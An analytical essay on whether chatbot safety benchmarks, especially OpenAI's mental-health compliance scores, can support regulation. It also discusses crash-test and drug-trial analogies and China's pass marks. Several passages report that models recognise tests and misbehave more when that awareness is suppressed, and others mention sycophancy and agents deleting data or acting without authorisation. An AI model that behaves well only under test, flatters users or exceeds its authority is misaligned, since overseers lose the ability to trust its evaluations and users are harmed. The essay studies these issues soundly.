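OpenAI reduced this risk by asking outside specialists to review its definitions. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated replies from different models or advised on the approach. Some did more than one of these jobs, so a clinician who had shaped the guide may also have rated the replies. OpenAI does not say whether the raters knew which model had written each reply.

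### Three measurements that don't line up

The automated tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The clinicians rated about 1,800 replies in total. The live figures are estimates from recent use of ChatGPT.

| Area | Automated compliance score, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Fall in automated non-compliance | Fall in undesired answers according to clinicians, from GPT-4o | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in live traffic |
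|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% | about 80% |

The third column converts the scores into the same form as the other results. A rise from 27% to 92% means non-compliance fell from 73% to 8%, or by 89%. After this conversion, the automated tests show a much larger improvement than the clinicians found for psychosis and emotional reliance, and a slightly larger one for suicide.

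The columns can't be compared directly because they use different baselines. The automated tests and live estimates compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-5's predecessor, GPT-4o. If GPT-4o was better than the August version, the clinicians would find a smaller improvement. The live estimate for suicide also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model.

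The different baselines are unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. The clinicians probably also saw different conversations from the automated grader, applied a stricter standard, or both. The October model failed in 8% of the psychosis conversations. If the conversations and standard had been the same, a 39% fall would mean that GPT-4o had failed in about 13% (8 ÷ 0.61), compared with 73% for the August version of GPT-5. For emotional reliance, the same calculation gives about 5% for GPT-4o, compared with 50% for the August model. It is hard to believe that GPT-4o was ten times better in this respect, since its flattery had forced OpenAI to withdraw an update in April. For suicide, the calculation gives a plausible 19% for GPT-4o, compared with 23% for the August model.

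OpenAI could have resolved this uncertainty by running GPT-4o through the automated tests or by publishing the share of replies that clinicians found undesirable. If that share was 60% for GPT-4o, the October model gave undesired answers in 37% of the difficult psychosis conversations, compared with 9% if GPT-4o's share was 15%.

### What the grader counted as compliant

The technical details are in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day. Language models graded the replies, and the main metric was "not_unsafe", meaning that a reply contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. The addendum's scores for mental health and emotional reliance match those in the main report, which describes them as compliance with "desired behaviors".

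That description claims more than the metric measures. A reply can contain nothing disallowed and still be cold, overlook a warning sign or fail to mention a helpline. A score of 92% is therefore best read as meaning that 8% of the replies contained prohibited content, not that the other 92% were good.

The self-harm figures in the addendum and the main report don't match. In the addendum, scores rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on a test of conversations about the intent to self-harm, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on a test of requests for instructions. No weighted average of 87.4% and 80.5% can produce the 77% that the main report gives for the August model, so OpenAI must have used different conversations or a different scoring method. Non-compliance fell by 47% and 44% on the addendum's tests, compared with 61% in the main report. Both documents show a substantial improvement, but a regulator's estimate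 of its size would depend on which one they had read.

Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. How good this is depends on how common undesirable replies were. If half of the replies were undesirable, two people marking them at random in those proportions would agree 50% of the time. With a fifth undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time, only slightly less than the clinicians' lowest figure of 71%.

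Even with this disagreement, a 52% fall over several hundred replies is too large to attribute to the choice of raters alone, and if strict and lenient clinicians both rated replies from each model, their differences would largely average out. The individual scores are much less certain. If a grader perfectly reproduced one clinician's judgements, its ratings would still differ from another clinician's on about a quarter of the replies, whereas fewer than a tenth failed the automated tests.

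### Tests built from earlier failures

OpenAI built the automated tests around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". This helps to expose faults, but it also favours a newer model because of regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually due partly to luck or to something peculiar to the occasion, so cases selected for extreme results tend to score closer to the average when measured again.

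Suppose two models are equally safe, and each fails 1,000 of 10,000 difficult conversations. The developer builds a test from the 1,000 that the older model failed. Some of those failures happened by chance, so on a second run the older model fails only 700 and scores 30%. The newer model's failures are mostly in other conversations, so it fails only 300 of the 1,000 and scores 70%. Non-compliance seems to have fallen by 57%, although the models are equally safe. A test built from the newer model's failures would have made the older model look safer.

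OpenAI reran the August model on the finished tests, which corrects for chance failures but leaves the older model's persistent weaknesses over-represented. The size of the remaining bias depends on which models produced the failures, and OpenAI does not identify them. The bias is probably smaller for suicide and self-harm, where the August model passed 77% of the conversations and the measured improvement was smallest.

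Another weakness of the tests for psychosis and emotional reliance is that they came out of the same project as the October model. They did not exist when OpenAI released the August model, so nobody could have used them to improve that model. OpenAI doesn't state whether it kept the test conversations separate from the training data.

OpenAI later described the selection effect in jailbreak testing. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), two older models scored lower on a set of jailbreaks, which was "expected" because the prompts had been designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

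OpenAI states in both documents that choosing hard cases also makes the absolute error rate unrepresentative. The 9% failure rate for suicide and self-harm is much more likely to overstate than to understate the failure rate in ordinary conversations on the subject. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million of about 800 million users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Taking 9% of that figure to get 108,000 people a week would be meaningless, because the 9% comes from conversations that OpenAI picked for their difficulty.

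The live estimates avoid this problem because nobody chose the conversations for an earlier model's failures. They are the best evidence in the publication that the model improved in use. But OpenAI gave only the percentage fall. A 65% fall would leave 3.5% of replies in such conversations non-compliant if the August rate was 10%, or 0.35% if it was 1%. If 1.2 million people each received one such reply a week, 42,000 of the replies would be non-compliant in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

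The live figures also cover only the conversations that OpenAI's detection system finds. The company says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the rare cases, and that small changes in method can significantly change the results. A person who hides their distress well may be missing from both the count of users at risk and the count of poor replies.

### What outside testers found

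Two weeks before OpenAI's publication, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported the opposite trend. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts and counted 52 harmful replies from GPT-4o and 63 from GPT-5 (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*). The group probably tested the August version of GPT-5. If its result is right, OpenAI chose an unusually poor baseline for its automated tests, and the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o gives a fairer idea of the progress.

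The evidence for a decline is weak, though. If the two sets of replies are treated as separate samples, the models differ by 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +22. Comparing the models prompt by prompt might narrow the interval. The group also wrote the prompts and decided what counted as harmful, and it campaigns against the way technology companies handle such content. The test is stronger evidence that GPT-5 could give harmful answers to direct requests than that it did so more often than GPT-4o.

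In November, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist tested ChatGPT-5 by role-playing several characters, including a suicidal teenager and a person with psychosis. Lawes reported for the British broadcaster LBC that they found it had "affirmed, enabled and failed to challenge" delusional beliefs. OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) records the test in a database of AI incidents and hazards. Experienced clinicians can recognise a bad reply that a grader following a taxonomy might pass, and they can steer a conversation as a patient would. But a handful of conversations can't establish a failure rate, and the reported findings include no comparison with an earlier model. The findings are compatible with a score of 92%, which allows for 80 failures in 1,000 difficult conversations.

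Some outside results were favourable. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) simulated 2,160 crises based on real cases and had four models reply to each message. GPT-5 did best by a wide margin. Its replies improved the simulated situation 91.9% of the time in the suicide scenarios and an average of 86.7% of the time across all six kinds of harm, while the weakest model averaged 25.8%. The 91.9% measures whether replies help, while OpenAI's 91% measures whether they comply with policy, so the similarity is a coincidence. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, who had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study of heavy users, also found the new model significantly better in simulated crises.

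Different tests can rank the same models differently. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reran several published sets of prompts and found that GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12% of those about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%. But according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on its internal tests. The researchers had an interest in the outcome because they sell a competing chatbot, Ash, which had a harmful-reply rate of 0.4% in their comparison. This is a reason to discount the gap between Ash and the other models, but it doesn't obviously explain why GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.

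The largest outside test came in August 2026 from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI behaviour. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model versions from several companies. Over 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated graders looked for. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

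Transluce was more independent than OpenAI's own testers, and it released its transcripts and grades for others to check. It still relied on simulated people and language-model graders. It could test the oldest models only through the developer interface, where they may have behaved differently than in the public apps. With those reservations, the results support OpenAI's claim that its models have become much safer since GPT-4o.

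Newer models often give helpful and harmful content in the same reply, according to Axios' *Study* (2026), and a compliance score can miss this fault. A model may urge a user to seek support and then help with writing that appears to be about the user's own suicide. Such a reply could pass if the grader gives credit for expressing concern, but fail if the grader looks for prohibited content.

Results can be worse when testers check for a specific action. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were good at recognising distress but often failed to refer people to help (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The models gave no referral in about 35% of the test conversations, according to the text of *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026), although its headline misstates the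 figure as a share of chatbots.

Other failures occur outside the model's replies. ChatGPT is supposed to notify parents when a teenager seems to be in danger, and even a perfect score for the model's wording would not show that these alerts work. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that they had failed. The same month, the child safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

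### Former employees and the courts

Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has argued that AI companies are more likely to publish material that reflects well on them. Raicu quotes this criticism in *About Chatbot Psychosis* beside OpenAI's claim that it reduced poor responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's choice of figures partly supports Adler, because the company published the relative fall in live traffic but withheld the rate itself. But its estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning drew attention to the scale of the problem, and it has since published several scores that got worse.

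Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in early 2024, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", a remark repeated in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. She left long before the October update, so she can't speak to its quality. But if OpenAI foresaw the danger, it could have started measuring it before October 2025, when it added emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests.

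OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by late 2025, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In one, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT gave him instructions and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, they also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content without intervening. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT encouraged him to seek help.

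No court had ruled on these claims by early 2026, when a judge combined a number of the cases into one Californian proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerge. Raine died before GPT-5 existed, so even a finding against OpenAI would not show that the October scores were wrong. If the allegation about flagged messages is true, OpenAI's software detected the danger and the failure came afterwards, which a test of single replies would not measure.

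### OpenAI's later measurements

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks after the October model's scores, reported that the company's next everyday model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October model on the tests for mental health and emotional reliance. Early measurements from live use suggested that the new model handled mental-health conversations slightly better and emotional reliance worse, but both results had wide margins of error because such conversations are so rare.

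OpenAI then replaced some fixed conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. Its standard tests evaluate only the final reply, while the new ones evaluate every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that progress had become hard to see on some earlier tests because scores were close to the maximum.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% for self-harm in the new tests with simulated users, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. The share of replies that broke the policy had therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. If failures were independent, a conversation with ten replies would have a 65% chance of containing at least one violation, up from 29%. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true figures would be lower.

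OpenAI released the model anyway. A trial with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and the company promised to investigate why this differed from the results with simulated users. The simulated users may have been too unlike real ones, or the trial may have been too small to detect a change in such rare conversations. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which is correct.

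Scores are hard to compare over time, even for the same model. On the standard self-harm test, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88.4% in the May 2026 system card and 84.6% in the August one, while GPT-5.5 Instant fell from 87.8% to 84.4%. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, and that it retests the latest versions of older models. A shift of nearly four points from such causes is more than half the 5.9-point gain reported for self-harm intent in the October 2025 addendum.

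Some later announcements are harder to interpret because they don't give a baseline. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 10% to 15%. Scores for text also don't carry over to speech. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its older voice mode scored 57% for mental health and 72% for self-harm on a set of synthetic prompts, while the replacement scored 84% and 98%.

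In September, OpenAI released a public benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. The October 2025 tests fit that description fairly well.

### What "91% compliant" tells a regulator

A regulator who read in October 2025 that GPT-5 was 91% compliant on suicide and self-harm could infer that a language model had found no prohibited content in about nine out of ten replies to a set of hard conversations. With 1,000 conversations, the margin of sampling error would be about two percentage points. The regulator could also infer that GPT-5 had probably improved since August, because the clinicians' ratings and the live estimates also showed improvement, and neither relied on the automated grader's marks for the test. Transluce has since found a similar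 trend across several companies, which supports that conclusion further.

The size of the improvement is much less certain. Estimates of the fall in poor replies about suicide and self-harm range from 44% to 65% across the addendum, the main report, the clinicians and the live traffic, and they use two different baselines. A regulator could reasonably say "roughly half" but should be wary of anything more exact.

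The 91% score does not show that 9% of suicidal users receive a dangerous reply, that the other 91% receive good help, or that ChatGPT is safer than a competitor that scores 88% on its own test. It also could not serve as a fixed legal minimum unless the test were fixed too, because OpenAI's own scores for a product with the same name changed by almost four points in three months.

It also doesn't show what people did after reading the replies. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but hid them from her therapist, parents and best friend before she died. For someone in her position, a reply that recommends professional help may meet every requirement in a taxonomy and change nothing, but the automated test would still mark it as compliant.

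## Whether behaviour in a test carries over to use

OpenAI's compliance scores describe how its models replied in a set of test conversations. A regulator wants to know how the models will behave in future conversations, so the scores are useful only if the same behaviour carries over. Car safety depends on a similar inference, since nobody can crash every car in every possible way. Politicians often cite car safety as an example for AI to follow, but Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the comparison is mistaken and that benchmark scores cannot guarantee that a language model is safe.

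### The crash-test argument

The argument starts with crash tests, most of which in America use a speed of 56 km/h. The results apply to lower speeds because of Newton's second law, F = m × a. A slower car decelerates less sharply when it hits a wall, so the force on it is smaller, and a car that protects its passengers at 56 km/h should also protect them at 40 km/h. Drug trials rely on theory too. Pharmacologists have reason to think that body weight affects how a drug acts, so results from patients of one weight support predictions about other patients of similar weight. In both fields, a theory of cause and effect helps testers choose which cases to test and work out what the results imply about the rest.

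Stanovsky and colleagues then argue that no such theory exists for language models. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights set during training, and nobody can list which features of a prompt affect it. The model may respond to some features only because of coincidences in the training data. For example, some models that answer questions about pictures tended to say "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a".

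Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy for children. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe request does, a toy that refuses everything containing that word will get a perfect score. It may still answer a dangerous request without the word. Testers can't know which coincidences a model has learned, so the researchers conclude that testers can't know whether any benchmark, however large, represents future use. The researchers add that disclosing the training data wouldn't solve this, and that mathematical proofs of a large model's behaviour are far beyond current methods.

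The argument wrongly assumes that prediction always requires a causal theory. A pollster can estimate an election result from a random sample without knowing why people vote as they do. Similarly, a random sample of last month's conversations can be used to estimate last month's defect rate without knowing how the model works. Stanovsky and colleagues consider benchmarks that represent real use, but object that developers will keep changing their models until the models pass. A held-out test avoids this problem because developers can't tune their models to it.

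A regulator needs a theory to predict cases unlike those in the sample, such as a new kind of request or a changed product. Even with physics, engineers can't predict every kind of crash from one test. A frontal crash test reveals little about side impacts, and in the 1990s some airbags that met the legal standard killed children and small adults in low-speed collisions. But engineers can name most of the factors that matter, such as speed, angle and passenger size, and add a test for each. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a request to a chatbot can vary.

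### Twenty wordings of the same request

A model's safety score can vary with the wording of the test requests. Suppose a tester gives a model 160 harmful requests, each worded in 20 ways, and calculates a separate safety score for each of the 20 wordings. If the scores ranged from 75% to 95%, a company could publish a much better score without changing its model by choosing the wording after seeing the results.

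Some of this variation would occur by chance even if all the wordings were equally safe, because each score covers only 160 answers. If a model answered safely 90% of the time and every answer varied independently, the highest and lowest of 20 scores would differ by about nine points on average. Answers to different wordings of one request are unlikely to be fully independent, so chance should produce a smaller range. Still, a range of five points would be weak evidence that some wordings are more dangerous. A 20-point range would be stronger evidence, because chance would produce only about 15 points on average even for a model that answered safely half the time.

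The benchmark would still be useful even if scores varied by 20 points with the wording of the requests. A model that scores between 75% and 95% across 20 wordings is very probably safer on those requests than one that scores between 20% and 40%. A score from one wording is imprecise, but testers can measure how imprecise it is by trying several.

### Best performance and dependable performance

The newest models can be inconsistent even on simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

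Those five models also scored 100% on a more generous measure, which gives credit for at least one success in four tries. This measures a model's best performance, while the 86% measures its dependable performance. A researcher can use best performance to find out whether a model can do a task at all, but someone who will act on every answer needs the dependable figure. Among 12 models that Kelly and colleagues highlight, best performance ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while dependable performance ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

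Arithmetic accounts for part of the drop. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. A single-try score of 97% can therefore be correct and still make the model look more dependable than it is. This matters for safety because 97 good answers from a chatbot about painkillers don't undo the harm of three lethal ones.

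The benchmark probably makes models look less dependable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because its designers started from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The results don't show how often a chatbot will refuse a harmful request one time and accept it another. A safety tester can measure that in the same way, by repeating and rewording each request and reporting the share of requests for which every reply was acceptable.

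### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen had to write software to make its cars detect emissions tests, but models can develop this ability without anyone intending it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the Olmo 3 models at several stages of training. It found an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones before the models had learned to act as assistants, and the distinction became clearer after the next stage of training.

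Better test design may not remove every clue that a model is being tested. As the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out, some risks arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to AI models. A model given such work can reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details are.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use when asked, using 746 records of conversations and computer tasks. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The researchers treat this as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never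 consider the question otherwise. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's private traffic.

Estimates of how often models recognise a test without being asked vary widely. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives 10% to 15% for the same model in behavioural audits, where an automated investigator tries to provoke bad behaviour, and 1% to 3% for earlier models. The figures presumably come from different tests, so a single recognition rate for a model means little.

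Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues found internal signs of the distinction between testing and use in all six models they studied, but at least 93.9% of each model's replies to a set of honesty questions didn't mention a test. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which replies would mention one. Researchers also can't count such mentions when a developer hides the model's reasoning, which is why *Propensity Inference* (2026) had to leave some models out of its count.

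For its newest models, Anthropic instead looks for evidence inside the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which appeared in November 2026. In 43% of the audit records, internal evidence suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But cheema objects that the system card barely indicates whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

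### How far recognition changes the score

Several experiments have tried to measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic system card that reports "moderate increases in misaligned behavior" from one such change. The altered model misbehaved more than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.5 but less than the unaltered Sonnet 4.5, and other changes of this kind had much smaller effects. Suppression may also disturb something else in the model, although random changes of the same kind had little effect.

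A model's awareness of being tested can raise or lower its safety score. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, gave openly available models harmful tasks while weakening or strengthening this awareness. When it was weakened, the share of tasks that Qwen3 carried out rose from 20% to 42%, so an ordinary test would have shown about half the rate that might occur in use. The share for another model, QwQ, fell from 36% to 29% when awareness was weakened and rose to 56% when it was strengthened. QwQ may have carried out more harmful tasks when it treated them as unreal, in which case a test would overstate the danger.

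Other evidence is mixed. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their safety scores. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which mentioning the test had little effect on how reasoning models behaved, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to doubt a good score, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves well only when tested.

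A regulator can still work out how much recognition could be hiding. Suppose the chatbot with a measured defect rate of 0.5% recognises a share *a* of its test prompts, never produces a defect on those, and treats the others as it treats the public's. Its defect rate in use is then

rate in use = measured rate ÷ (1 − *a*)

If the model recognises 43% of the prompts, the rate in use is about 0.9%. If it recognises 80%, the rate is 2.5%, and if it recognises 99%, the rate is 50%. The calculation assumes the worst about the prompts that the model recognises, and Anthropic's figures come from audits that may be easier to spot than ordinary safety prompts. But when recognition is common, even a small error in estimating *a* changes the answer a lot.

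Developers and evaluators already take the problem seriously. According to Heidari and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report lists evaluation awareness as a key development of the past year. They also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a new model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

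### What changes after the test

Even if a model behaves the same in tests and in use, the product people use may differ from the one tested. For example, when someone asks Claude Fable 5 about certain topics, an older model may answer instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Those sessions probably include many of the most dangerous requests, so a defect rate for Fable 5 alone would leave out some of the answers the public receives.

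Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the standard safety tests for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can use directly. The public gets the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, under the name Fable 5.1. Those safeguards probably make the public product safer than the tested one in biology and cybersecurity. But a developer could also test a model behind a strict filter and then sell access to it without one.

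Real conversations can be much longer than those in tests. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on, yet about two thirds of safety benchmarks rely on single exchanges. Suppose a chatbot's defect rate is 0.5% for its first ten replies and 3% after that. A test of single exchanges would correctly measure a rate of 0.5%. If defects were independent, someone who received 60 replies would have a 79% chance of seeing at least one, compared with 26% if the rate had stayed at 0.5%.

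A defect can do more harm when a model has tools. A chatbot that suggests the wrong dose of a drug leaves the decision to a person, but an agent connected to a hospital's records can enter that dose itself. Kelly and colleagues left tools out of their benchmark so that the results would reflect the model alone. That makes sense for comparing models, but the benchmark doesn't cover a model that a customer has connected to email, files or a payment system. The real records that Li and colleagues collected include cases of agents deleting data or taking actions nobody had authorised.

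Businesses that build products on a model write their own system instructions, which tell it what role to play and what to avoid. The developer can't test every set of instructions in advance. A model that passed its tests as a general assistant might behave differently as a flirtatious companion or as a sales agent told never to lose a customer.

The model may also change before a regulator has finished examining it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, and Fable 5.2 was available by mid-November. An inspector who needed four months to assess the June model would have finished after Anthropic had replaced it. Small updates can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did.

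### What drug trials have that benchmarks lack

Medicine seems to be a counterexample to the crash-test argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and regulators still approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. If regulators can judge a drug on statistical evidence, they could judge a chatbot the same way.

Stanovsky and colleagues accept that drug regulation doesn't require complete causal knowledge, but respond that pharmacologists have a theory they can correct when a drug causes unexpected harm, while nobody has one for deep learning. Their response understates what statistics can show without a theory. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug, a placebo or another treatment. With enough patients, the groups are alike on average in age, illness and everything else, including things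 nobody measured. If the groups' recovery rates then differ by more than chance can explain, the drug is very probably the reason, whether or not anyone knows how it works.

The reply therefore shows that safety evidence doesn't always need a causal theory, but it doesn't justify treating benchmarks like trials. Trials follow what happens to people, and the best ones count outcomes such as deaths and strokes, while benchmarks count model outputs. A benchmark can show that one model produces fewer defects than another on the same prompts, but not that its users are better off. Researchers also usually fix a trial's main outcome and analysis in advance, whereas developers run safety benchmarks repeatedly while they tune their models. An approved tablet has the same ingredients as the one in the trial, but a model may be changed after testing, or may recognise a test and respond differently.

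Randomisation alone doesn't ensure that a drug trial's result carries over to other people. Trial patients are often younger or healthier than those who later take the drug, so doctors rely on human bodies working in broadly similar ways. That assumption can fail badly when a trial leaves out an important group. Thalidomide, sold for morning sickness without adequate tests in pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. A regulator who extends a benchmark score to untested users or longer conversations makes the same kind of assumption with much less background knowledge to support it.

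Developers could run something closer to a drug trial by randomly giving some users a new version of a chatbot and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's. OpenAI's trial of GPT-5.6 Sol with real users was a step toward this, but the published result concerned undesirable replies, not injuries. Serious injuries may be so rare that a trial would have to be enormous. If a new version doubled the risk of a serious injury from one user in 100,000 to two, researchers would need about 2.4 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has enough users for a trial of that size, but most chatbots don't.

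## What happens when a law sets the number

Companies already have commercial reasons to want good safety scores. A law can add a stronger one, since a company may be unable to sell a product that misses the required score. The fifth premise is that the score keeps its meaning under this pressure. China sets minimum percentages for chatbots, New York City makes employers publish a ratio but sets no minimum, and the European Union tells companies to choose their own thresholds. There are not yet good measurements from before and after any of these rules took effect, but there are for car emissions rules, which are therefore a better guide to how companies respond.

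### China's pass mark for chatbots

In February 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published the test in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Companies use it when they file a public-facing AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main figures.

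Both documents list the same 31 safety risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", a heading that begins with incitement to subvert state power but also covers terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including danger to their physical or mental health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information. The company writes questions about these risks, asks its model a random sample of them, and counts the answers that contain none of the 31. It also tests whether the model refuses the questions it should refuse and answers those it should answer.

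| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The limit on refusals is sensible because a chatbot that refused everything would fail the third test, which includes questions about Chinese history, culture and geography, and about gender, age and health.

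The 90% mark applies to the sample as a whole, with no separate mark for each risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions, only 20 have to be about danger to health. A chatbot that failed all 20 and passed everything else would score about 99%. If it failed every question on all seven violations of people's rights, with 20 questions on each, it would still score about 93%. The refusal test might not reveal these failures either, since its questions have to cover only political values and discrimination.

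A company could also dilute the test. The minimum numbers for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, which leaves 870 that the company can divide among the risks as it likes. Suppose a chatbot fails 200 of the 1,130 and so scores 82%. If the company adds 870 easy questions that the chatbot passes, the score rises to exactly 90%, although the chatbot has not changed.

TC260 lets the company do the assessment itself, provided that senior managers sign the report. The size of the main question bank is only a recommendation, so having fewer than 2,000 questions does not affect the overall result. The 90% mark is a requirement. It appears in the main text of the 2025 standard, while the question banks and refusal percentages are in an appendix of reference methods.

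The 2025 standard also suggests that companies build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it "to optimize the model", and then test again. It does not require companies to keep those questions out of the final assessment, so a company could tune its model on the same questions that are later used to calculate its pass rate.

In practice the regulator seems to demand more than the written minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a press report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. Officials also test the models themselves. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that companies give the authorities test accounts and may have to retrain their models several times before the regulator is satisfied.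 One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can adjust the model and try again.

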